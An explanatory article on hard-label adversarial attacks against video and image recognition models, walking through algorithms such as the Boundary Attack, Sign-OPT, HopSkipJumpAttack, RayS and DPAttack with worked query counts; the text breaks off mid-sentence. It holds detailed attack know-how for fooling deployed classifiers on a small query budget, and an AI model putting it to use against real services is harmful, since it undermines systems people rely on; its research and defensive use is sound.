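# Hard-label attacks on video recognition models and their query costs

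## What is a hard-label attack on a video classifier?

A hard-label attack on a video classifier, also called a decision-based attack, alters a video until the classifier gives it a wrong label. The attacker has no copy of the model and sees no probabilities, so the only guide is the label returned for each version submitted. For a clip of a surfer, the classifier returns "surfing" until an alteration works, then a different label, such as "billiards".

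The idea comes from work on still images, and the image literature is still much larger. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in a survey titled *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), found 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, meaning attacks in which the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, presented what they believed to be the first black-box attack on video, which used probabilities as well as labels. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) still describes attacks on video understanding as less explored than attacks on image tasks.

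### The classifier and the altered clip

A video classifier is a function F that assigns one of K labels to a clip x. The clip is a block of T×H×W×C numbers, where T is the number of frames, H and W are the height and width of each frame in pixels, and C is the number of colour values per pixel. The running example is a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values, so x consists of 602,112 numbers between 0 and 255.

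Studies in this literature usually use 16 frames per video. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) sampled 16 frames evenly from each video in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used 16 consecutive frames in every set-up but one, where they used 32, in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, which presented the first hard-label attack on video to use visible patches.

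An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model misclassify it. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the alteration is often minimal, so that a person still recognises the original class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, that is, if F(x_adv) ≠ y, where y is the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label chosen beforehand. With 101 possible labels, any of 100 will do for an untargeted attack but only one for a targeted attack, which is a large part of why targeted attacks need more queries.

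If we blend the surfing clip into a billiards clip one per cent at a time, the label flips at some mixture. That mixture lies on the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible clips (here 602,112 dimensions) where the predicted label changes. Hard-label attacks usually begin on the other side of this boundary from the clean input. In Suya and colleagues' description, the attacker takes a reference input that already has the desired label, then tries to reduce its difference from the clean input without losing that label.

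Each step of that work uses queries. A query is one clip submitted and one answer received, and the query budget is the most queries an attack may use on one clip. Jiang, Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one. If a service took one second per clip, using those budgets would take just under three hours and about fourteen hours. Suya and colleagues give practical reasons for a limit: services cap the rate of requests and charge for them, and many near-identical inputs may look suspicious. They also describe an exception, in which the model runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware and the attacker can query it without limit.

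### Four levels of access

An attacker has the most access in the white-box setting where, by NIST's definition, they know the model's architecture, parameters and training data. They can therefore compute directly which way to change each of the 602,112 input values. Few outsiders have this much access, but the setting is useful for testing a model against the worst case. NIST also recognises intermediate "gray-box" cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

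In a score-based attack, the attacker cannot inspect the model but can submit clips and see a probability or similar score for one or more classes. The 2019 attack by Jiang, Ma and colleagues is score-based, since each query returned the top label and its probability. The method of Wei and colleagues is also score-based, although it is easily mistaken for a hard-label attack because it builds on Opt-attack, an image attack designed for labels alone, and most of its search uses only labels. But it decides which frames to alter by ranking them by the probability of the top class, and an attacker without that number could not carry it out as published.

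In the hard-label setting the top label is all that comes back.

In the remaining case, the attacker cannot query the target at all and has to prepare the clip without testing it. The attacker usually attacks a surrogate, a model run locally, and hopes that the result also fools the target. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that must evade a victim's detector when its author cannot try the detector first. A recent example for video is *FeatureFool* (2025), which has "zero-query" in its title.

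Authors don't all use these names the same way. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* calls its method decision-based but guides it with object keypoint similarity, a graded measure of how closely two sets of body joints agree, which is far more informative than a class label. When comparing query counts between papers, it is safer to check what each query returned than to rely on the attack's name.

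### Do services really hide their scores?

Researchers usually justify studying label-only access by arguing that real services withhold scores. Jiang, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that growing security and privacy concerns were making raw scores harder to obtain, especially for video models in security-critical uses. They gave no example, and the public documentation of video services offers mixed support for their claim.

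Google's Video Intelligence service, which labels the contents of submitted videos, also returns confidence scores. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels* prints a confidence value beside the labels for segments, shots and individual frames. An attacker targeting this service would therefore have no reason to rely on labels alone.

Google's Nest cameras are a label-only case. According to Google's *CameraPerson Schema*, the message a camera sends after detecting a person contains identifiers, a timestamp and the state of the event, but no confidence score. However, people don't submit clips to a Nest camera, so making 10,000 queries would mean staging 10,000 scenes in front of the lens.

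General-purpose models offer a closer match to the research setting. According to Firebase's *Generate structured output (like JSON and enums) using the Gemini API*, a developer can restrict Google's Gemini models to a fixed set of labels, and the input may include video. One output format, which Firebase recommends for classification, returns a value from the developer's list. A clip-sorting tool that uses this format and passes on only that value is a hard-label video classifier, whether or not the underlying interface offers probabilities in another way.

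At least one video company has also withdrawn numbers it used to return. TwelveLabs' *Migration guide* marks the "score" and "confidence" fields of search results as deprecated in version 3.0 of its Marengo model and tells developers to use each result's rank instead. The change applies to search, not classification, and the guide gives no security reason for it.

Label-only access exists, but there is little evidence that it is becoming the norm for video. A better reason to study hard-label attacks is that they need less information from the model. They work just as well against a service that returns scores, because the attacker can ignore them, while score-based attacks stop working as published once the scores are removed. If a hard-label attack succeeds against a model with a modest number of queries, hiding the model's scores will not protect it.

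### How large is a change?

A claim of success means little without a measure of how far the altered clip is from the clean one, because an attacker who may change anything can simply submit a different video. Researchers use several such measures.

The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the 602,112 values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L0 measure is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes. An adversarial patch is a visible region pasted over part of a frame, and its natural measure is the occluded area, the percentage of the video's pixels that patches cover. Mean absolute perturbation is the average size of the change over the entire clip.

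These measures can rank two changes in opposite orders. Suppose one attacker brightens every value in the running example by one step out of 255, while another turns a 20-by-20-pixel black square white in one frame.

| Measure | Whole clip brightened by 1 | One 20×20 square, black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change (L∞) | 1 | 255 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | about 776 | about 8,830 |
| Changed pixels (L0) | 200,704 | 400 |
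| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 0.2% |
| Mean absolute perturbation | 1.0 | about 0.5 |

By L2 the square is more than eleven times the larger change. By mean absolute perturbation it is half the size.

The choice of measure also determines which changes an attacker can make. If no value may change by more than 10 steps, the attacker can't add the white square, and can paste in a piece of another video only where the two videos closely match. If at most 1% of pixels may change, the attacker can paste in a small piece but can't use the faint brightening. An attack that takes few queries under one rule can be impossible under another, however many queries the attacker makes, so query counts are comparable only between attacks that follow the same rule.

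The rule also affects where an attack can start. A clip of the target class is allowed as a patch that covers 100% of the video, and the attacker can then shrink it. The same clip would normally exceed an L∞ limit. Jiang, Ma and colleagues therefore started their targeted attack from such a clip with no limit on the size of changes, then tightened the limit step by step while keeping the target label as the top prediction.

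An attacker must also choose which frames of a video to change. NIST divides video attacks into dense ones, which perturb every frame, and sparse ones, which perturb a few. The frames a sparse attack changes are its keyframes. A sparse attack can make larger changes in fewer places while the average over the whole clip stays about the same. In a test by Wei and colleagues on 30 clips, the most selective setting altered only about 2.6 of the 16 frames. Mean absolute perturbation over the whole clip barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6, but within the altered region it rose from 3.8 to 8.0. These numbers don't measure how noticeable the changes are to a viewer.

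### Datasets, target models and metrics

Nearly all the test clips in the papers discussed here come from three public datasets of human action videos. UCF-101 has 13,320 clips in 101 categories, and HMDB-51 has about 7,000 in 51 categories. Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training clips and about 20,000 validation clips in 400 categories.

Four networks are common targets, differing mainly in how they combine information over time. C3D slides small three-dimensional filters across height, width and time together. LRCN extracts features from each frame with an image network and feeds them in order to a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames. Non-local networks combine information at each position in the clip with information from every other position. TPN, the temporal pyramid network, combines features that correspond to faster and slower action. All four designs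 date from 2020 or earlier, so the query counts measured on them are for fairly old models. Wei and colleagues and Jiang, Chen and colleagues reported the accuracies below for clean clips.

| Target model | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 85.9% (Wei), 86.3% (Jiang, Chen) | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| LRCN | 64.9% | 37.4% | not tested |
| Non-local | 74.4% | not tested | 74.8% |
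| TPN | 84.1% | not tested | 77.3% |

Some of these models classify poorly even without an attack. LRCN mislabels more than 60% of HMDB-51 clips, so counting those clips as successes would make an untargeted attack look very effective. Jiang, Chen and colleagues therefore attacked only clips that the model had first classified correctly. They drew one clip per category, so each clip changes the UCF-101 result by about one percentage point.

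The fooling rate is the share of attacked videos whose label changes as intended. Papers report it next to an average query count, which depends on the kind of average used. Wei and colleagues gave the median, which is hardly affected by a few clips that need very many queries. Jiang, Chen and colleagues gave the mean over all videos, including those where the attack failed. In their comparison, an image attack that they had adapted to video fooled C3D on only 9.9% of UCF-101 clips and averaged 9,090 of the 10,000 queries allowed. Such a mean is a poor guide to how many queries a successful attack needs, because it mostly reflects clips on which the attack used all or nearly all of its budget.

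The fooling rate needs the same caution in the hard-label setting. An attack that starts from a clip the classifier already mislabels can reach a 100% fooling rate simply by keeping the clip misclassified. It uses its queries to make the change to the original video smaller, so the occluded area or perturbation that remains when the query budget runs out is more informative.

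## How do hard-label attacks find adversarial images?

Hard-label attacks on video models use search methods that researchers first developed for still images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to search, compared with 602,112 for the video in the running example.

Nearly every small change to a clean image leaves its label unchanged, so an attacker learns almost nothing from one about what to try next. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, so hard-label attacks first find a point there and then look for others closer to the clean image. The attacks differ mainly in how they use queries after reaching the boundary.

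### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they presented as the first effective hard-label attack on complex models and natural images. An untargeted attack can start from pure noise that the model misclassifies, and a targeted one from any image that the model assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats three steps:

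1. Draw a random change and adjust it so that the new image is exactly as far from the clean image as the current one. This is a sideways step, along a sphere centred on the clean image.
2. Submit the result. If it no longer has a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack), discard the step and draw another.
3. Otherwise move a little towards the clean image and submit again, keeping the new position only if the attack still succeeds there.

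The attack also uses the labels to adjust the length of its steps. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so a short sideways step should land on the adversarial side about half the time. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving within the length of a step, and the attack shortens the sideways step. It also shortens the inward step when that fails too often, and the search has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

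The resulting images were very close to the originals. On ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs, their median squared distance from the originals was less than half that achieved by a well-known white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack took about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, while DeepFool, another white-box attack, needed 44 passes through the network. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people would clearly see a cat in an image that the model still labelled as a Dalmatian.

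### Opt-attack and the ray distance

The random walk uses many of those queries on steps that fail and are thrown away. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) replaced the walk with numerical optimisation. Wei and colleagues later adapted this method, Opt-attack, to video.

Optimisation needs a quantity that changes gradually, and a label doesn't. The distance to the boundary usually does. For a direction θ, the ray distance is

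g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which F(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so only its direction matters. In a targeted attack the condition becomes F(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t, where t is the target label. Turning θ slightly usually changes g(θ) slightly, even for models such as decision trees that have no gradients at all. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g.

Measuring g takes two searches. A coarse search moves outwards from the clean image in equal steps until the label changes, and a binary search then repeatedly halves the last interval until it is short enough. The coarse search is needed because a ray can leave a region of wrong labels and enter it again further out, so a binary search over the whole ray could settle on the wrong crossing.

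To find out how to turn θ, the attacker adds a small random vector u, measures g again, and computes

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u,

where β is a small number, 0.005 in the published experiments. This is a finite difference, an estimate of slope from two nearby measurements. If g fell, moving θ against ĝ turns it towards u; if g rose, it turns θ away. A single random direction gives a very noisy estimate when there are thousands of values, so Cheng, Le and colleagues averaged 20 of them. They then updated θ to θ − ηĝ, choosing the step size η by trying several.

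### A worked example with every query counted

Suppose an input consists of only two numbers. The clean input is (0, 0), and the model gives a wrong label whenever the first number is 3 or more. The boundary is a vertical line, and the nearest adversarial input is (3, 0), at distance 3. The attacker does not know where the boundary is and starts in the direction θ = (1, 1).

To keep it readable, the example uses β = 0.2, a single random vector u = (0, −1), and a fixed step size η = 0.25. The binary searches stop when the interval is shorter than 0.01. After the first measurement, the attacker knows roughly where the boundary is, so later searches start from the old distance and shrink it by 10% at a time.

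| Stage | Distances submitted | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse search along (1, 1) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | label changes between 4 and 5 |
| Binary search | 4.5, 4.25, 4.125, 4.188, 4.219, 4.234, 4.242 | 7 | g ≈ 4.25 |
| Local search along (1, 0.8) | 4.25, 3.825 | 2 | label changes between them |
| Binary search | 4.038, 3.931, 3.878, 3.852, 3.838, 3.845 | 6 | g ≈ 3.845 |
| Local search along the updated θ | 4.25, 3.825, 3.443, 3.098 | 4 | label changes between the last two |
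| Binary search | 3.270, 3.356, 3.313, 3.335, 3.346, 3.340 | 6 | g ≈ 3.35 |

The update happens after the fourth row. The slope is (3.845 − 4.25)/0.2, or about −2.03, so ĝ is about (0, 2.03) and the new θ is about (1, 0.49). This round uses 30 queries and reduces the distance from 4.25 to 3.35.

Of those 30 queries, 12 are for the first measurement, 8 for one random direction, and 10 for the last measurement. With 20 directions at 8 queries each, the round would take 12 + 160 + 10 = 182 queries, most of them used to estimate slopes.

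This is why Opt-attack still needed many queries. On ResNet-50 it reached a mean L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, Opt-attack was slightly worse than the Boundary Attack at about 141,000 queries.

### One query per direction

In the third row of the table, the first query along (1, 0.8), at the old distance of 4.25, returned a wrong label. The boundary in that direction must therefore be closer than 4.25, so the attacker already knows that g has fallen. The attacker used the next seven queries only to find out by how much.

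Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, built an attack on this observation. For each random u, Sign-OPT submits one input in the direction θ + βu at the old distance g(θ). If the label is still correct, g has risen and the sign is +1; if it is wrong, g has fallen and the sign is −1. The estimate is the average of the signed vectors:

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) · u, summed over Q random vectors.

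In the example, the sign is −1 and ĝ is (0, 1). A step size of 0.5 moves θ to (1, 0.5), almost the same point as before, using 23 queries instead of 30. With 20 directions, the round would take 42 queries instead of 182. The estimate is cruder because a direction that lowers g a lot counts the same as one that barely lowers it, but the attacker can try many more directions with the same number of queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues used 200 directions for every update and still measured g properly after each update.

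HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) published in the same year in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, takes one label per random vector too, but collects the labels around a point on the boundary. The aim is to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight across it. Each round has three parts:

1. A binary search between the current adversarial image and the clean image finds a point x_b very close to the boundary.
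2. The attack draws B random vectors u of length one and submits x_b + δu for each, with δ very small. A vector scores +1 if the result is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. After subtracting the average score from each score, the attack averages the vectors weighted by these scores, and the result estimates the normal.
3. The attack steps along the estimated normal, deeper into the adversarial region, halving the step until the label is the wanted one. The next round begins with another binary search back towards the clean image.

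The binary search always stops slightly on the adversarial side of the boundary, so more than half of the nearby points tend to score +1 whichever way the normal points. Subtracting the average score corrects for this small imbalance.

In the two-value example, an attacker at the boundary point (3, 3) finds that nearby points to the right are adversarial and those to the left aren't, so the average points right. The first step is as long as the current distance from the clean input (0, 0), which is 4.24, and leads to (7.24, 3). The binary search back towards (0, 0) meets the boundary at (3, 1.24), 3.25 from the clean input. Although the step led away from the clean input, the attacker ends up closer to it because the search follows a different line back and crosses the boundary at a nearer point.

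HopSkipJumpAttack starts with 100 vectors and increases the number with the square root of the round number, so 20,000 queries allow roughly 40 rounds on a 224-by-224 image. After 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues measured a median L2 distance of 0.84 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 2.71 for the Boundary Attack and 5.26 for Opt-attack. At 5,000 queries, Opt-attack had a much smaller median distance than the Boundary Attack, 13.91 against 31.95, so which of the two does better depends on the number of queries. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJumpAttack still had a median distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

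HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT used similar numbers of queries when Cheng, Singh and colleagues compared them on small images. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster early on, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the clean image. Similar results are unsurprising because both methods collect one bit per random direction.

### Attacks that never estimate a gradient

RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, gives up on gradients and limits the attacker to far fewer directions. It is an untargeted attack for the L∞ measure, under which every value may change by up to the same amount. Successful changes under that rule often push every value to the limit, up or down, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. According to the account by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, it works like this:

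1. Start with +1 for every value and measure the distance to the boundary.
2. Divide the values into two equal blocks. Flip all the signs in one block, and keep the flip only if the boundary is now closer. Do the same with the other block.
3. Divide into four blocks, then eight, and so on, until the change is within the limit or the queries run out.

With eight values there are 256 possible directions, but RayS tests at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 flips, so it can miss the best direction. It works on images because neighbouring pixels often need changes of the same sign, so flipping a large block is a sensible early guess.

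RayS still uses binary searches to measure distances. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these searches and, like Sign-OPT, saves queries by comparing candidate directions instead of measuring the distance to the boundary for each. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and submits both results at the same distance. If only one is adversarial, that direction is better. If neither is, the attack keeps its old direction. If both are, it reduces the distance until one of them is no longer adversarial or it reaches a limit on the number of reductions.

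SurFree, published by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer in 2021, also minimises L2 distance without estimating a gradient. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, describe it as trying a series of directions chosen by geometry. In their tests against Inception-v4, an image network, SurFree had a mean distance of 38.5 after 2,000 queries, compared with 48.2 for Sign-OPT. By 10,000 queries Sign-OPT was ahead, with 8.8 to SurFree's 13.8. Against Swin Transformer, a more recent design, Sign-OPT overtook SurFree between 4,000 and 6,000 queries. Estimating a gradient uses hundreds of queries before the image improves, so an attacker with few queries available may do better by trying directions one at a time.

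### Success rate and perturbation size

Some of these results give the size of the change after a fixed number of queries, and others give the share of images on which the change was small enough. One attack can do better than another on the first measure and worse on the second.

Suppose two attackers each use 1,000 queries on ten images, and a change counts as small enough if its distance is at most 3. The first attacker gets to distance 2 on five images but stays at 20 on the other five. The second gets to 4 on all ten. The second attacker has the lower mean distance, 4 against 11, but the first has the higher success rate, 50% against 0%. If the limit were 5, the second attacker would do better on both measures.

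This happens in practice. Cheng, Singh and colleagues reported both numbers for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, counting an attack as successful when the L2 distance was below 3.0:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt-attack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | mean 209.6, success 0% | mean 83.9, success 2% | mean 23.2, success 8% |
| 30,000 | mean 17.4, success 16.6% | mean 16.8, success 14% | mean 3.0, success 50% |
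| 160,000 | mean 4.6, success 41.6% | mean 4.3, success 34% | mean 1.2, success 90% |

At both 30,000 and 160,000 queries, Opt-attack has a smaller mean distance but a lower success rate than the other attack, so which one ranks higher depends on the measure. Sign-OPT is clearly better than both attacks on both measures.

Because these attacks start with an adversarial image, Cheng, Singh and colleagues preferred to compare search methods by the image's distance from the original. A success rate is often more useful for judging the danger to a particular system, provided the distance limit reflects a change that would matter, because it measures how many inputs an attacker with a given budget could successfully alter.

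The Boundary Attack's mean distance of 17.4 after 30,000 queries seems inconsistent with the median of 2.71 that Chen and colleagues found after 20,000 queries on the same type of network. A few images on which the attack barely progressed could explain the gap by raising the mean, although differences in software and test images may also have contributed.

### Momentum: ARS-OPT

Most of the work after Sign-OPT went into better estimates of the gradient. In December 2025 Xu and colleagues changed what the attacker does with the estimate. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to ray search: a second vector m accumulates past updates, so that the search keeps moving in a direction that has worked over many rounds. One round goes as follows:

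1. Mix the current direction with the momentum to get a lookahead direction, θ' = (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. At θ', use one query for each of several random directions to learn whether g rises or falls, as in Sign-OPT, and combine the signs into one vector v.
3. Measure the slope of g along v with a finite difference. This needs exact distances, but for only one direction.
4. Use the slope to update θ, and a scaled-up version of the same estimate to update m.

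The scaling in the last step makes the estimate equal to the true gradient on average. For an idealised version of the attack, Xu and colleagues proved that the gap between g and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Nobody has shown that g is convex for the boundary of a real network, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

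The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images per target, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The numbers below are mean L2 distances at those query limits.

| Target and goal | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT in a smaller search space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.92 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 16.28 | 12.69 | 7.38 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 9.90 | 7.21 | 3.99 |
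| Swin Transformer, targeted | 19.95 | 6.96 | 3.79 |

Momentum greatly improves targeted attacks on Swin Transformer but doesn't help untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where plain ARS-OPT does worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. The version in the last column also restricts the random directions to 9,408 dimensions, and on Inception-v4 this accounts for more of the improvement than momentum does. QEBA, a 2020 attack that also searches a smaller space, beats every surrogate-free version of ARS-OPT in the untargeted test on Inception-v4, with 3.66 at 10,000 queries.

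Xu and colleagues also report success rates for untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An attack succeeds if its L2 distance is below √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values in the image. This threshold corresponds to a typical change of about 8 out of 255 per value. With 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. A version that also uses information from two surrogate models reached 78.8%.

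### Fifty queries: DPAttack

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for query budgets far below these. Their untargeted attack, DPAttack, builds on RayS and ADBA but starts from a better guess than a row of +1s.

The guess requires no queries. The attacker divides the clean image into small square blocks and breaks each one down into coarse and fine wave patterns, much as JPEG compression does. They measure how much each pattern varies across the image, generate random noise that varies by the same amount in each pattern, convert it back to pixels and keep only the signs. Natural images vary most in their coarse patterns, so the resulting direction has patches of pixels with the same sign. Liu and colleagues found that standard networks are generally most sensitive to changes in those coarse patterns. On ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction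 and 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The search then flips signs as ADBA does, but its blocks follow the patches in the starting direction. Equal-sized blocks would cut across the patches, and a block that mixes helpful and harmful flips may bring no overall gain.

Liu and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet images for each setting and counted an attack as successful if no value changed by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. The success rates on ResNet-50 were:

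| Queries allowed | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is large at 50 queries and mostly gone by 1,000, which suggests that its success at small budgets depends largely on the starting guess. A version with a fixed block size, which saves the roughly 15 queries DPAttack otherwise uses to choose one, succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries, too few for much searching. The new search matters more when more queries are available. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, the new starting direction succeeded on 75.5% of images when combined with ADBA's search, no better than a start from all +1s, and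 on 85.5% when combined with the new search.

The figures in the HopSkipJumpAttack column look too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median L∞ distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well inside the 0.05 limit, but Liu and colleagues found only 21% inside it. Liu and colleagues may have run a version that minimises L2 distance, or used other settings that don't suit this test. ADBA is the more meaningful comparison.

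The query averages in the same experiment cover only successful attacks. With 1,000 queries allowed, HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 164 queries and ADBA 163, but HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 20.5% of images and ADBA on 93.5%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues included failures in their averages for video, so those averages aren't comparable with these.

DPAttack's lead also shrinks on harder targets. With 50 queries against CLIP, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images and ADBA on 7.5%. With 1,000 queries against an ImageNet model trained to resist adversarial examples, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% and ADBA on 45.0%. That difference is seven images out of 200 and could easily be due to chance.

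Many of DPAttack's successes would count as failures in Xu and colleagues' test, so its 50 queries are not directly comparable to ARS-OPT's 10,000. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 0.05 produces an L2 distance of about 19.4, while the limit Xu and colleagues set for an image of that size is about 12.3.

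## Why does a label tell the attacker less than a score?

An attacker submits two altered versions of the surfing clip, and the classifier labels both "surfing". If it also returns a probability of 0.92 for the first and 0.71 for the second, the attacker keeps the second change and builds on it. With labels alone, the attacker has no reason to prefer either version.

Hard-label attacks can make up for the missing scores, but only by using extra queries. How many they need depends heavily on where the attacker is searching, and the number is surprisingly small near the decision boundary.

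### No credit for a near miss

In an extreme case, a change has ten parts, the attacker can set each part in one of two ways, and the label flips only when all ten are right. An attacker who sees only labels has to try about half of the 1,024 possible combinations on average. If the attacker also sees a score that rises with each correct part, 11 queries are enough, one for the starting combination and one to test each part. Real classifiers are easier to fool because many different changes flip the label, but the attacker still learns very little from a change that doesn't flip it.

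Information theory gives a way to measure how little. If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability p, each answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

| Share of candidates that change the label | Average information per query |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 20% | 0.72 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
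| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

If a query has a 5% chance of returning "yes", a "no" gives the attacker only 0.07 bits of information, while a "yes" gives 4.3. On average, the attacker needs about three and a half such queries to learn as much as from one query where both answers are equally likely. If the chance of a "yes" is 0.1%, they need almost 90.

A probability given to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits. A label from UCF-101's 101 categories has the same upper limit, but near a given clip nearly every answer is the original label, and the attacks described so far use only whether the label is one the attacker wants. Bits measure how unpredictable an answer is, and an unpredictable answer isn't always useful. Still, the table shows why the Boundary Attack adjusts its sideways steps until about half of them succeed.

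### What a distance costs

Many hard-label attacks replace the missing score with a distance, the ray distance g(θ), which they measure by binary search. If the attacker knows that the boundary lies somewhere in an interval of width W and wants to locate it to within ε, the search takes

n = log₂(W/ε) queries, rounded up.

In the worked example above, the label changed between 4 and 5 and the search stopped at 0.01, so it took log₂(100) queries, which rounds up to 7. The number of queries grows slowly as the clips get farther apart or the search gets more precise. In the running example, two clips whose values typically differ by 65 steps out of 255 are about 50,000 apart in L2 distance. Finding the boundary between them takes 16 queries to within 1 and 23 queries to within 0.01.

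Binary search uses queries efficiently, because each answer gives a full bit of information if the boundary is equally likely to be in either half of the interval. The query count becomes high when an attack measures many distances very precisely, as Opt-attack does to estimate slopes.

The attacker has to measure g precisely. In a search space of 10,000 dimensions, the slope of g along a random direction is typically about a hundredth of the steepest slope. If the steepest slope is 1 and the attacker moves θ by 0.005, g changes by about 0.00005. Measuring that change to within a tenth, starting from an interval 0.1 wide, takes 15 queries, so 200 directions take 3,000. Halving the starting interval saves only one query per direction.

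### Starting from a misclassified clip

A score-based untargeted attack can start at the clean clip and follow the falling score until the label flips. A hard-label attack has no score to follow, so it usually starts from a misclassified clip. In the running example, a clip of the target class might be 50,000 from the clean clip, while a finished adversarial clip that differs by one step in every value is only 776 away. The attacker has to halve the starting distance about six times to get that close.

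Limited feedback also constrains some score-based attacks. V-BAD, the 2019 attack by Jiang, Ma and colleagues, receives a probability only for the top label. Its targeted version has to start from a clip of the target class to keep that class's probability visible, while its untargeted version starts from the clean clip. The team tested both versions on I3D, which extends an image network's filters across time, and on CNN+LSTM, an image network followed by a recurrent one. No pixel value could change by more than 5% of its range, and the averages below cover successful attacks only.

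| Target model and dataset | Untargeted, from the clean clip | Targeted, from a clip of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 3,642 queries | 60,687 queries |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 1,152 | 34,260 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 54,528 |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 784 | 84,294 |
| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 197 | 44,944 |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 293 | 70,897 |

The untargeted attacks used between 0.4% and 6% as many queries as the targeted ones. The starting point can explain at most part of this difference, because targeted attacks are harder wherever the search starts. But an attacker who could see the probability of every class could start a targeted attack from the clean clip.

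### How good is a direction built from signs?

Labels become much more useful once the attacker reaches the boundary. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack use only one bit per random direction, and the loss compared with knowing the slope in each direction can be calculated exactly.

Let w be the unit vector along the true gradient of g in a d-dimensional search space. The attacker draws q random unit vectors u₁, …, u_q at right angles to each other. Let aᵢ = w·uᵢ, which is the slope along uᵢ as a fraction of the steepest slope. A good measure of an estimate is the squared cosine of its angle to w, which is 1 when the estimate points exactly the right way and 0 when it is at right angles to the true gradient.

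If the attacker knows every slope exactly, the best estimate they can build from these directions is Σ aᵢuᵢ. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states this result in a proposition taken from the theory of score-based attacks. The squared cosine between this estimate and w is Σ aᵢ². Since w has length one, its squared components along any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the squared component along each random direction averages 1/d. With q directions, the expected squared cosine is therefore q/d.

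If the attacker knows only the signs, the estimate is

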